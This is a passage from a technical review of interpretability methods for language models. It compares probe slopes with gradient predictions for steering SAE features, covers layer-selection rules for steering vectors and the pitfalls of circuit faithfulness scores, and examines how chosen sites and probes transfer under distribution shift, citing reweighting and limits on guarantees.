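To compare a probe with an intervention, Guo and colleagues converted the probe into a prediction. If the output rises by $\beta$ for each unit of a feature's activation across natural prompts, the probe implies that adding one unit will raise the output by $\beta$. The gradient-based prediction is

$$\alpha = \mathbb E\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $H$ is the activation and $\Delta(H)$ is the edit.

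The predictions can differ because a feature's activation rises and falls with other parts of the network's state that the edit does not change. For example, suppose two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, but changing that coordinate alone has no effect. A straight line fitted across prompts may also have a different slope from the network's response near each prompt. In ablation, the size of the edit also varies between prompts, and it may be largest where the network is most or least sensitive. Guo and colleagues prove that these three sources account for the whole gap.

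They tested both predictions on SAE features from one layer each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The 11 tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They selected features using 7,063 prompts, evaluated them on 1,755 others, and measured changes in the log-probability of the right answer. For features chosen by an activation-based importance test, the median gradient prediction for steering was 3% to 5% as large as the probe's.

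Guo and colleagues found that, for features chosen for their large probe slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the measured response to a small steering step. The winner's curse does not explain this gap, because they re-estimated the slopes on the evaluation prompts. The gradient predictions matched the measured responses almost exactly, as they should for small steps.

Ablation is a harder test because it removes a feature's whole activation. Errors in the table are in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

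| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probes' sign scores are below the 50% expected from guessing because Guo and colleagues counted every prediction of no change as wrong. The probes often predicted no change because they used only the last token of the prompt, and many features were active only on earlier tokens. Average error is a fairer comparison, and the gradient's was still lower on all four models. Averaging over token positions mostly fixed the probes' problem with earlier tokens, but their predicted effects were still too large and differed in sign from the gradient's predictions for 16% to 54% of features.

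Gradient predictions become less reliable as the edit grows. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to a feature's highest observed activation, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the features from the importance test, depending on the model. At five times that amount, the share was 65% to 74%.

The choice of score also changed which features ranked first. Guo and colleagues checked, in 28 combinations of model and task, how often each score's top feature was the one with the strongest steering response per unit. Picking at random would find that feature in about three of the 28.

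| Steering step | Gradient | Probe slope | Importance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| Highest observed activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Five times the highest activation | 5 | 3 | 2 |

They also chose sets of up to ten features on one part of the data and ablated them on the rest. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or probe slope in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance test in 23, although the interval for the average difference included zero. The gradient rule had an advantage because it chose sets to maximize the predicted size of this same effect, and a larger effect is not necessarily more useful.

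Gradient scores take little compute, because one backward pass per prompt gives a prediction for every feature at the layer. Picking the highest of thousands of scores still tends to overestimate the chosen feature's effect (selection optimism), so that effect needs to be measured separately.

### Choosing features by the words they promote

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use a different output-based score. They first pass a feature's direction through the model's output layer, a technique called the logit lens, and list the 20 tokens it favors most. They then amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. The output score is the increase in

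$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|\mathcal V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A feature therefore scores high if amplifying it makes the model likely to produce the words associated with its direction.

Arad and colleagues also gave each feature an input score, which is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on its list of 20. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores in late ones. A layer-8 feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing from "primary". A layer-22 feature associated with hair had an input score of 0 and an output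 score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer and counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each short steered text. The average rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features at random did not raise the average. Part of the gain comes from favoring late layers, but filtering by output score also helped within those layers, where the average started at about 0.8. The test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

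AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent check. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2 times). These ratios use Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered features as the baseline. The two- to threefold improvement in their abstract is closer to a comparison with the SAE scores that AxBench originally reported, 0.191 and 0.140. The gains may be somewhat overstated because the 0.1 threshold was the best of four on the same benchmark. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher, at about 1.07.

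### Choosing a layer from geometry

Testing an intervention at every layer is expensive, so several researchers have tried to predict the best layer from the activations used to build the steering vector. The low-compute rule that Hundia and colleagues tested ranks layers by $d'$, which measures how far apart the two classes are along the steering direction:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(v_+ + v_-)}}.$$

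Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the class averages along that direction, and $v_+$ and $v_-$ are the variances. The table shows the median share of the best layer's gain that the rule recovered, across five behaviors and three models.

| Task and activations used | Layer with highest $d'$ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
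| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some individual results were much worse than the medians. For hallucination in multiple-choice questions, steering Llama-3.1-8B at the layer with the highest $d'$ raised the rate of the behavior from 0.36 to 0.48, while steering at the best layer raised it to 0.80. For survival instinct in free text, the top three layers reached 0.50 on the same model, even with the averaging method that worked best overall, while the best layer reached 0.76.

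The final choice among the three layers still came from steering on validation prompts, so the second column does not show that geometry alone can pick a layer. The rule cuts the number of settings from 110 to 15, however. If all settings were equally good and their errors independent, this would also reduce selection optimism by about a third.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports a broader link between separation and steering, across 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models. Steerability was measured as how quickly the preference for the target answer grew with steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the class averages divided by the total variance within the classes. Its correlation with steerability across datasets and layers was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending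 on the model.

Differences between datasets do not help a researcher choose a layer for one behavior, so the more relevant correlation is the one that controls for the dataset. It was 0.74, or 0.56 when computed from ranks. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test how good the top-ranked layer was. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction. This suggests that good separation is a sign of a well-estimated vector, but it doesn't show that the network uses that direction to produce its answer.

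These correlations are compatible with Guo and colleagues' proof, which rules out a guarantee but not a useful correlation. The proof may not apply to some of these vectors. If two prompts differ only in their last token, the difference between their activations at that token is a natural one, and an average of such differences stays inside $V$, but an SAE feature's direction need not lie in $V$. Strong steering can push activations far beyond their usual range, even along a direction in $V$.

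A competing method, *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026), favors layers where the examples vary more. It treats the difference in activation for each contrastive pair as a point, measures the length of the shortest tree connecting all the points, and chooses the layer where this length is greatest. If variation within the classes grows while the class averages and the scaling of the activations stay fixed, the tree gets longer and the separation between classes gets worse. The two criteria can therefore rank layers in opposite orders.

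Nguyen and colleagues compared selection rules on six multiple-choice persona tasks. The table gives the average probability of the target answer, in percent, when steering at one layer. LayerNavigator is an earlier method that combines class separation with how consistently the pairs point in one direction.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Class separation | LayerNavigator | Tree length | Tree length, equalized |
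|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

On the two larger Qwen models, a randomly chosen layer did almost as well as a layer chosen by any of the rules, and steering barely changed the answers, so we can't tell from these results which rule is better. Hundia and colleagues compared their rule with the best layer but not with a random one, which makes it harder to tell how much of the recovered gain comes from $d'$.

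Nguyen and colleagues report that their method beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, with one, two or three steered layers. That count matches the variant in the last column, which scales all the differences to the same length before building the tree. The main version won seven comparisons, lost seven and tied one. This weakens the paper's explanation that LayerNavigator misses useful information in the lengths of the differences, because the variant that won more often also discards those lengths.

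A method that learned which layers to use by testing steering on labeled prompts averaged 81.3% and took 15.9 minutes, compared with 78.9% and 8.4 minutes for the main tree-length score. Saving seven and a half minutes is a weak reason to rely on geometry alone, although the time saved would matter more for long free-text answers that another model has to grade.

### Locating a decision without controlling it

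Editing a network at the place where it makes a decision may not change that decision. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions in which a model's only mistake was one wrong plus or minus sign. They used five models and two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. At the position where the model wrote the wrong sign, they applied the logit lens at every layer to find the layer where that sign's lead over the correct one was largest. For 70% to 100% of the errors with a clear lead, depending on the model and task, that layer was in the last quarter of the network.

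They then subtracted a "minus" direction at a few late layers. They chose the layers, direction and pass criteria using 1,000 cases, and fixed them before scoring another 2,253 cases. The table combines both sets where available and shows the results for determinants at the highest dose.

| Model | Errors with largest lead in last quarter | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Minus signs flipped in correct solutions |
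|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 95% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 63% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 3% | 1% |

Steering worked to some extent in four of the five models and failed in Phi-4, the model whose errors most consistently appeared late. On integration by parts, it flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors in Llama. Random directions of the same size flipped one of 923 cases across the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted that Phi-4 would resist steering before they scored the held-out data, and 23 of their 29 scored predictions passed.

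Phi-4 was hard to steer because about 15 late layers all contributed to the sign, and because it strongly favored the wrong sign on determinants, by a median of 17.8 logits. Removing the contributions of the top 15 layers reduced that lead by only about 1.3 logits. In an exploratory test, adjusting the dose for each case flipped the sign in about half of them, so Phi-4 was "unsteerable" only with this method at the original doses.

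The study provides a clear counterexample, but it covers only five models and uses a coarse location, the last quarter of the network, so it can't be used to estimate how localization and steerability are related in general. Phi-4's sign decision happened late but wasn't confined to a few layers, so measuring how many layers contribute might have revealed the problem.

The last column shows another mismatch between the score and the goal. In Llama, the edit flipped 95% of correct minus signs but none of the 72 correct plus signs, so the direction represents "minus" rather than "error". A researcher who counted only corrected mistakes would rate this intervention highly, although it would ruin most correct solutions with a minus at the targeted position.

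### When the faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

Scores based on interventions can also rank candidates wrongly. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely the network's output matches the original when they replace everything outside the circuit with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out that these replacements give the circuit unusual inputs, so a high score may partly reflect the circuit's robustness to those inputs.

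They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. For each circuit, they computed faithfulness on 100 prompts, using the difference between the full network's and the circuit's output probabilities. They also measured how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer on 100 other prompts. For three of the four language-model tasks, this meant the same answer as the full network, and for the fourth, a valid later year. The second measurement always used replacements from other prompts.

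Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, when both measurements used replacements from other prompts. It was worse by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. One point is a single test prompt, so sampling noise probably explains many of the reversals. Even an ideal score would often rank such close circuits differently on two samples of 100 prompts.

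Noise cannot explain the largest reversals. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping parts of a known circuit for parts outside it. On the task of completing a range of years, scores based on replacements from other prompts misranked 4.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 1.2 points, while scores based on zeros misranked 53.4%, with an average loss of 25.5 points. A circuit that performs well with zeros may therefore perform poorly with activations from real prompts.

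To test whether the replacements caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the full network's original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both sets. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so this does not show that a typical restoration works. Restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute on its own, so this procedure does not provide a better score.

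Steering avoids part of this difficulty because a researcher can score each candidate site by applying the exact edit and strength planned for use, then counting both corrected errors and damaged answers. If that takes too much compute to do at every site, a gradient or $d'$ can shorten the list before a final test with choices fixed in advance. The shortlist can still exclude the best site, and the final test will not reveal this because it covers only shortlisted sites. Steering a few randomly chosen sites outside the shortlist would give a rough check.

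## How do chosen sites fare when the data change?

A site can do well on new prompts from the source distribution but badly on prompts of another kind. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) measures this for probes that detect wrong answers to medical questions. It pairs each of 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, a clinical note and casual internet writing. In the clinical-note style, a question about heart failure becomes "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

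Mishra and colleagues trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, at every second layer of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the probes on the other 100 questions in all four styles.

### Three rules for picking the layer

The best layer had an average AUROC of about 0.78 on textbook prose. The drop in AUROC on the other three styles depended on the rule for picking the layer.

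| Rule | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each style separately | 0.095 |
| One layer, best on average over all four styles | 0.080 |
| One layer, best on textbook prose alone | 0.160 |

Someone who deploys a probe without labeled examples of the new styles can use only the textbook rule, because the other two rules need examples of right and wrong answers in every style. Picking a layer for each style also requires knowing the style of each incoming question.

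Picking a layer separately for each style gives the highest score in every style by definition, so a single compromise layer can shrink the gap only by scoring lower on textbook prose. The loss of 0.080 therefore does not mean that a compromise layer gives better probes.

The loss of 0.160 is probably too high. Mishra and colleagues seem to have picked the textbook layer using the same 100 questions that supply its textbook score, which would inflate that score. The scores on the other styles are less inflated because they played no part in the choice. When Mishra and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, the best layer still averaged 0.539 on textbook prose, 0.039 above guessing. If the real score were inflated by that much, the true loss would be about 0.12. The loss is probably overstated by less than that, because real differences between layers reduce the inflation and some of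 it carries over to the other styles, which use the same 100 questions.

Picking a layer for each style instead of using the textbook layer recovers 0.065. Luck could explain much of that too, because the best layer with shuffled labels averaged 0.563 on the three new styles. In a typical case, eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped the best layer's. The textbook layer may therefore be a poor choice for the other styles, or nearly as good as any. Choosing layers on one set of questions and scoring them on another would settle this.

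### Separating the site from the direction

A probe consists of a site and a direction fitted there, and either can fail on new data. Let $v_P$ be the direction fitted at a site on source data, $v_Q$ the one fitted there on target data, and $\theta_Q(s, v)$ the true score of direction $v$ at site $s$ on the target distribution. The shift then splits into three parts:

$$\theta_P(\hat s, v_P) - \theta_Q(\hat s, v_P) = \underbrace{\theta_Q(\hat s, v_Q) - \theta_Q(\hat s, v_P)}_{\text{direction}} + \underbrace{\max_s \theta_Q(s, v_Q) - \theta_Q(\hat s, v_Q)}_{\text{site}} + \underbrace{\theta_P(\hat s, v_P) - \max_s \theta_Q(s, v_Q)}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

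The remainder is the loss that no choice of site can prevent, for example because the new questions are harder for the model. Measuring the direction part requires refitting the probe on target data at the same site, and measuring the site part requires refitting it at every site, but few studies do both.

Mishra and colleagues came close to measuring how much of the loss comes from the direction when they trained probes on an equal mix of the four styles. They meant to keep the textbook layer, but their descriptions disagree on whether they did for two of the models. In the other two, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, mixed training raised the AUROC on the new styles by an average of 0.067 and 0.066, and lowered it on textbook prose by about 0.03. The total losses at the textbook layer were 0.162 and 0.148, so the direction accounts for roughly two fifths of them.

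Fitting the probe differently may help as much, without any examples of the new styles. Mishra and colleagues also tried a probe whose direction is the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, which they describe as built at the textbook layer. Its textbook score was 0.754, slightly lower than the original probe's, and it lost 0.075 on the new styles. This implies an average of about 0.68 on those styles, compared with 0.62 for the original probe at that layer.

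AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the answers, so it also misses failures caused by the cutoff that a working detector needs. For Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' questions, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on casual writing. A cutoff tuned on one style would be useless on some of the others, even with a good layer and direction.

### A different exam

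Mishra and colleagues then tested the same probe at the same layer on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The average AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.561. On medical questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, it was 0.65.

Choosing a better layer would have recovered little of this loss. Picking the best layer on the MMLU questions themselves added 0.016 to the score, and doing the same on 100 MedMCQA questions rewritten to look like MedQA questions added 0.030. Both gains are somewhat inflated because the layer was chosen and scored on the same questions. Mishra and colleagues report a best-layer score of 0.503 for the original MedMCQA questions, which cannot be right because the fixed layer scores 0.561.

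These comparisons use probes trained on MedQA at every layer, so they don't show how well a refitted probe could perform at a different layer. Mishra and colleagues do not report results for a probe both trained and tested on the original MedMCQA questions. Without those results, it is unclear whether the direction learned from MedQA failed on MedMCQA or these models' activations contain little information about which MedMCQA answers are right.

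The wording of the answers clearly affects the probe's AUROC. Rewriting only the questions left it at 0.559. When the language model that had produced the training data also rewrote the answers, the unchanged probe reached 0.727. Mishra and colleagues suspect that MedMCQA's wrong answers are unusually deceptive. Alternatively, the probe may have partly learned how the rewriting model phrases right and wrong answers, which would help it only on that model's text.

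Other changes in the data reduced performance only slightly. The AUROC of probes trained on seven medical specialties fell by only 0.031 on eight others. On 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, the AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, but 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller models. These results again come from the layer that scored highest on the same questions.

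### Steering vectors under changed prompts

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this problem for steering, covers 40 multiple-choice datasets, most about a single behavior or belief. Tan and colleagues swept all layers on validation data and found that the best one hardly varied between datasets, so they used layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat throughout. When they repeated the sweep on the datasets where steering worked worst, the best layer was the same in almost every case. A poor choice of layer therefore does not explain the weak effects, and a layer chosen for one behavior often suits another.

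The change in the data was an instruction added to the prompt, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Steerability was the slope of a line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the target answer. Across datasets, steerability before and after the change had a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. On average, steering worked less well after the change, especially for Qwen. The correlations do not reflect this loss, since they would be 1 even if every effect had halved.

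Tan and colleagues isolated the direction by fitting a second vector at the same layer with the changed prompts. They scaled the vectors to the same length and computed

$$\frac{\text{steerability of the old vector on the changed prompts}}{\text{steerability of the refitted vector on the changed prompts}}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the old direction is worse than one fitted to the new prompts. The ratio tended to be lower when the added instruction changed the model's unsteered answers more, although the rank correlations were only −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because people often want to steer a model toward something it does not normally do. They did not search for a new layer with the changed prompts, so it is unknown how much of the loss came from keeping the old layer.

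The average effect of steering can also change because a new dataset has a different mix of prompts, even if the site, the direction and the model's response to each prompt stay the same. For several datasets, steering moved the model away from the target answer on almost half the prompts. The effect often depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No".

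In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared seven kinds of training prompts on 36 of these behavior datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the same behavior, different kinds of prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. A change in a vector's direction after refitting is therefore not evidence that the old vector has stopped working.

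Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behavior. If that is right, refitting the vector on new prompts would not make steering reliable.

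### Circuits on other versions of a task

A circuit is a set of edges with no fitted direction, so a failure to transfer is stronger evidence about the choice of site. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 versions of four tasks. One version of the name task replaces people's names with single letters. In another task, the model reads a list of which object is in which box, then names the object in one of the boxes. The versions of this task differ in the length of the list or the position of the right object.

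For each version, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts using the gradient-based method EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges. They tested each circuit on 200 prompts from its own version and from related ones. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit's output favors the right answer as strongly as the full model's does, and 0 means the circuit does no better than a network with every edge replaced. Scores can exceed 1 if the circuit's output favors the right answer more strongly than the full model's.

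| Model | Found on | Tested on | Score on its own version | Score on the tested version | Score of the circuit found on the tested version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Two names | Letters | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 small | Letters | Two names | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two names | Three names | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three names | Two names | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
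| Qwen2.5-7B | First box | Eighth box | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Eighth box | First box | 0.93 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sums in digits | Sums in words | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The measured loss depends on which scores are compared. In the top row, the circuit's score falls by 0.17 when the names become letters, but the circuit found on letters scores 0.27 higher than it on the letter prompts. The fall of 0.17 also reflects any difference in how easily a circuit can reproduce the model on the two versions. The gap of 0.27 is closer to the regret on the target distribution because both circuits are tested on the same prompts.

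Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions in this way. They counted a transfer as failed if the gap was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether both would transfer or only one, with a median of 0.54 for pairs where both did and 0.55 for pairs where one did.

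Some of the failures may come from the search rather than the change in data. The noise estimate accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the search, and Méloux and colleagues found that repeating a search on resampled data can return quite different circuits. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit found on lists of three objects scored only 0.41 on lists of three, while the circuit found on lists of six scored 1.03 on them. The search on lists of three probably returned a weak circuit that would do badly on any version of the task. Running each search twice, on separate prompts from the same version, would show how large a gap to expect when the data don't change.

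Including target prompts in the selection data can prevent much of the loss. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on arithmetic alone scored 0.92 on arithmetic but −0.17 on the box task. A circuit found on an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, where a circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.60. Target prompts may not need to make up half the data. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on 30% name prompts and 70% sequence-copying prompts reached 88% of the name task's usual score.

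Mixing may produce a circuit that combines separate mechanisms, and you can't tell this from its high score. The mixed circuit can also do poorly on one of the tasks. With EAP, a cruder search method, the circuit for arithmetic and boxes scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on boxes.

### Sites that worked on new questions

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) chose sites on one set of questions and tested them on another. The models could answer a multiple-choice question or give up points to consult an expert, and they often consulted even when doing so was certain to lose more points than a wrong answer. To find where the stated penalty for consulting influences the decision, the researchers patched activations from one prompt into another that had the same question but a different penalty or wording, and measured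 how much the model's preference for consulting changed.

They scanned eight layers at three token positions, using 128 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. In each of three models, they then fixed one layer at the cost figure and one at the last token of the prompt. They tested these sites on 512 science questions from ARC-Challenge, with both the original instructions and a new version with different wording and costs. They subtracted the effect of random changes of the same size.

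In 18 of 36 comparisons, copying activations in either direction changed the preference as predicted, after correction for all 72 tests. The comparisons covered three models, two token positions, three differences between prompts and two versions of the instructions. Patching the last token reproduced the effect of describing the cost as a waiting time in all three models, but patching the number for the cost did not.

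Patching copies a whole activation and doesn't require fitting a direction, so the 18 successes are evidence that the sites themselves transferred. The last token is an easy case, though, because the model computes its response from the activations there. The 18 failures are harder to interpret because the effect may have moved to another site, or the difference between the prompts may have had little influence on the new questions. You and colleagues did not search for the best site on ARC-Challenge, so even where a site worked, another might have worked better. Their test also required the change to have a consistent direction, but not to be as large as the original effect.

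### The best place to probe can depend on the shift

In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) compared sites in a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images. They trained a new probe for every site and dataset, so a difference between two sites on the same dataset cannot come from an outdated probe direction. The data shift is between the images used to train the network and those used to train and test the probe.

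They probed eight points inside every layer on 11 datasets. The table shows the best accuracy over all layers, in percent, for three of those points: the layer's output (the usual choice), the normalized input to the feed-forward block, and the hidden activations inside that block.

| Dataset | Layer output | Feed-forward input | Inside feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.6 | 96.6 | 91.6 |
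| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92.1 | 92.2 | 85.3 |
| Pets | 89.2 | 89.5 | 83.5 |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 78.0 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Photographs with speckle noise | 59.8 | 60.0 | 63.4 |
| Sketches | 33.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 |

The hidden activations did worst of the three on the datasets that Odonnat and colleagues consider close to the training images, and best under stronger shifts. The last layers did worse than earlier ones under strong shifts, but were the best again after the whole network was fine-tuned on the new dataset.

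Odonnat and colleagues conclude that distribution shift is the main cause. They did not measure the shift directly but inferred its strength from how well the network performed after fine-tuning. Noisy images are also harder to classify, so the results do not fully separate the effects of shift and difficulty. Fine-tuning also trains the last layers on the same task that the probe then performs, which could make those layers best regardless of what caused the earlier decline.

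In the full results, always probing inside the feed-forward block would lower accuracy by up to 7.0 percentage points compared with the best of the eight points on each dataset. Always probing the block's input, which Odonnat and colleagues recommend when the shift is hard to detect, would lower it by at most 3.8. Both figures are for the best layer on each dataset, which the researcher would have to know already. Under strong shifts, choosing the wrong layer would be especially harmful inside the feed-forward block, where accuracy falls steeply toward the end of the network.

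## Can any of these methods guarantee performance on changed data?

Suppose a researcher has unlimited prompts from the source distribution and must choose between two attention heads. The prompts come in two types. Head 1 has an effect of 0.9 on type A and −0.3 on type B, while head 2 has an effect of 0.6 on both. If a share $a$ of the prompts is type A, the average effects are

$$\theta_1(a) = 0.9a - 0.3(1-a) = 1.2a - 0.3, \qquad \theta_2(a) = 0.6.$$

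The source distribution has 90% type A, so head 1 has the largest effect, 0.78. If the target distribution has only 30% type A, head 1's effect is 0.06. Choosing head 1 gives zero regret on the source and 0.54 on the target.

None of the earlier methods would reveal the problem. With unlimited data the standard errors are zero, so a selective-inference correction leaves the estimate at 0.78. Held-out source prompts also give 0.78, and head 1 ranks first on every random half of the data. These results are all correct for the source distribution, and the gap of 0.72 comes entirely from the distribution shift.

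A better analysis of the same data would not help, because the source data look the same whether the target has more than 75% type A, which makes head 1 the right choice, or less, which makes it the wrong one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove a general version for checkpoints, the copies of a network that researchers save during training. If two checkpoints disagree on one input, a target distribution could consist of that input alone, and either checkpoint's answer could be the correct one. No rule that uses only source data can pick the best checkpoint in both cases.

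The proof allows any target, so a rule could still work for the shifts that occur in practice. But the paper's experiments show that limiting the loss of source accuracy does not limit the loss of target accuracy. The paper's own rule reduced measured source accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points, yet it reduced target accuracy by at least one point in 76 of 540 training runs.

A guarantee for the target data therefore needs an assumption about how the target relates to the source. Neither Asiaee's patching intervals nor Certified Circuits provides a guarantee for a new distribution. The intervals apply to a declared distribution of inputs, and Certified Circuits allows for a few edits to the dataset.

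### Reweighting the source data

If the researcher knows how common each type of prompt is in the target, the source data can be enough. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of input $x$ under the source and the target, and let $f(x)$ be the effect on that input. Then

$$\mathbb E_P\!\left[w(x)f(x)\right] = \mathbb E_Q\!\left[f(x)\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

In the example, a type A prompt gets a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and a type B prompt a weight of 0.7/0.1 = 7. The reweighted effect of head 1 is 0.27 − 0.21 = 0.06, which is smaller than head 2's.

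With limited data, reweighting costs precision, because a few prompts carry most of the weight. If effects vary equally within the two types, the variance grows by a factor of

$$\mathbb E_P[w^2] = 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac13\right)^2 + 0.1 \times 7^2 = 5,$$

so 1,000 source prompts are worth 200 target prompts. If only 1% of the source were type B, they would be worth about 20.

If the source contains no type B prompts, there is nothing to reweight. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, warn that this is likely for raw images and text. They estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires target inputs but no labels:

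$$w(x) = \frac{n_P}{n_Q}\cdot\frac{\Pr(\text{target}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{source}\mid x)},$$

where $n_P$ and $n_Q$ are the two sample sizes. If the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, every source prompt gets a weight of zero. You and colleagues reduce this problem by applying the classifier to a network's learned features, where the two distributions usually overlap more.

Reweighting also assumes that the effect on a given type of prompt stays the same. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested the corresponding assumption in psychology, using two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. The data cover 680 studies at 65 sites. For every pair of sites that ran the same experiment, they used one site's results to predict the other's, adjusting for participant characteristics such as age, gender, education and politics.

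The adjusted 95% prediction intervals contained the other site's result too rarely, sometimes less often than unadjusted intervals. The sites also differed in ways that the recorded characteristics did not capture, and the adjusted intervals did not account for this. Jin and colleagues cite similar evidence from welfare-to-work experiments, where differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. A researcher who groups prompts by topic or length could miss important differences in the same way.

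### Bounds over a set of possible targets

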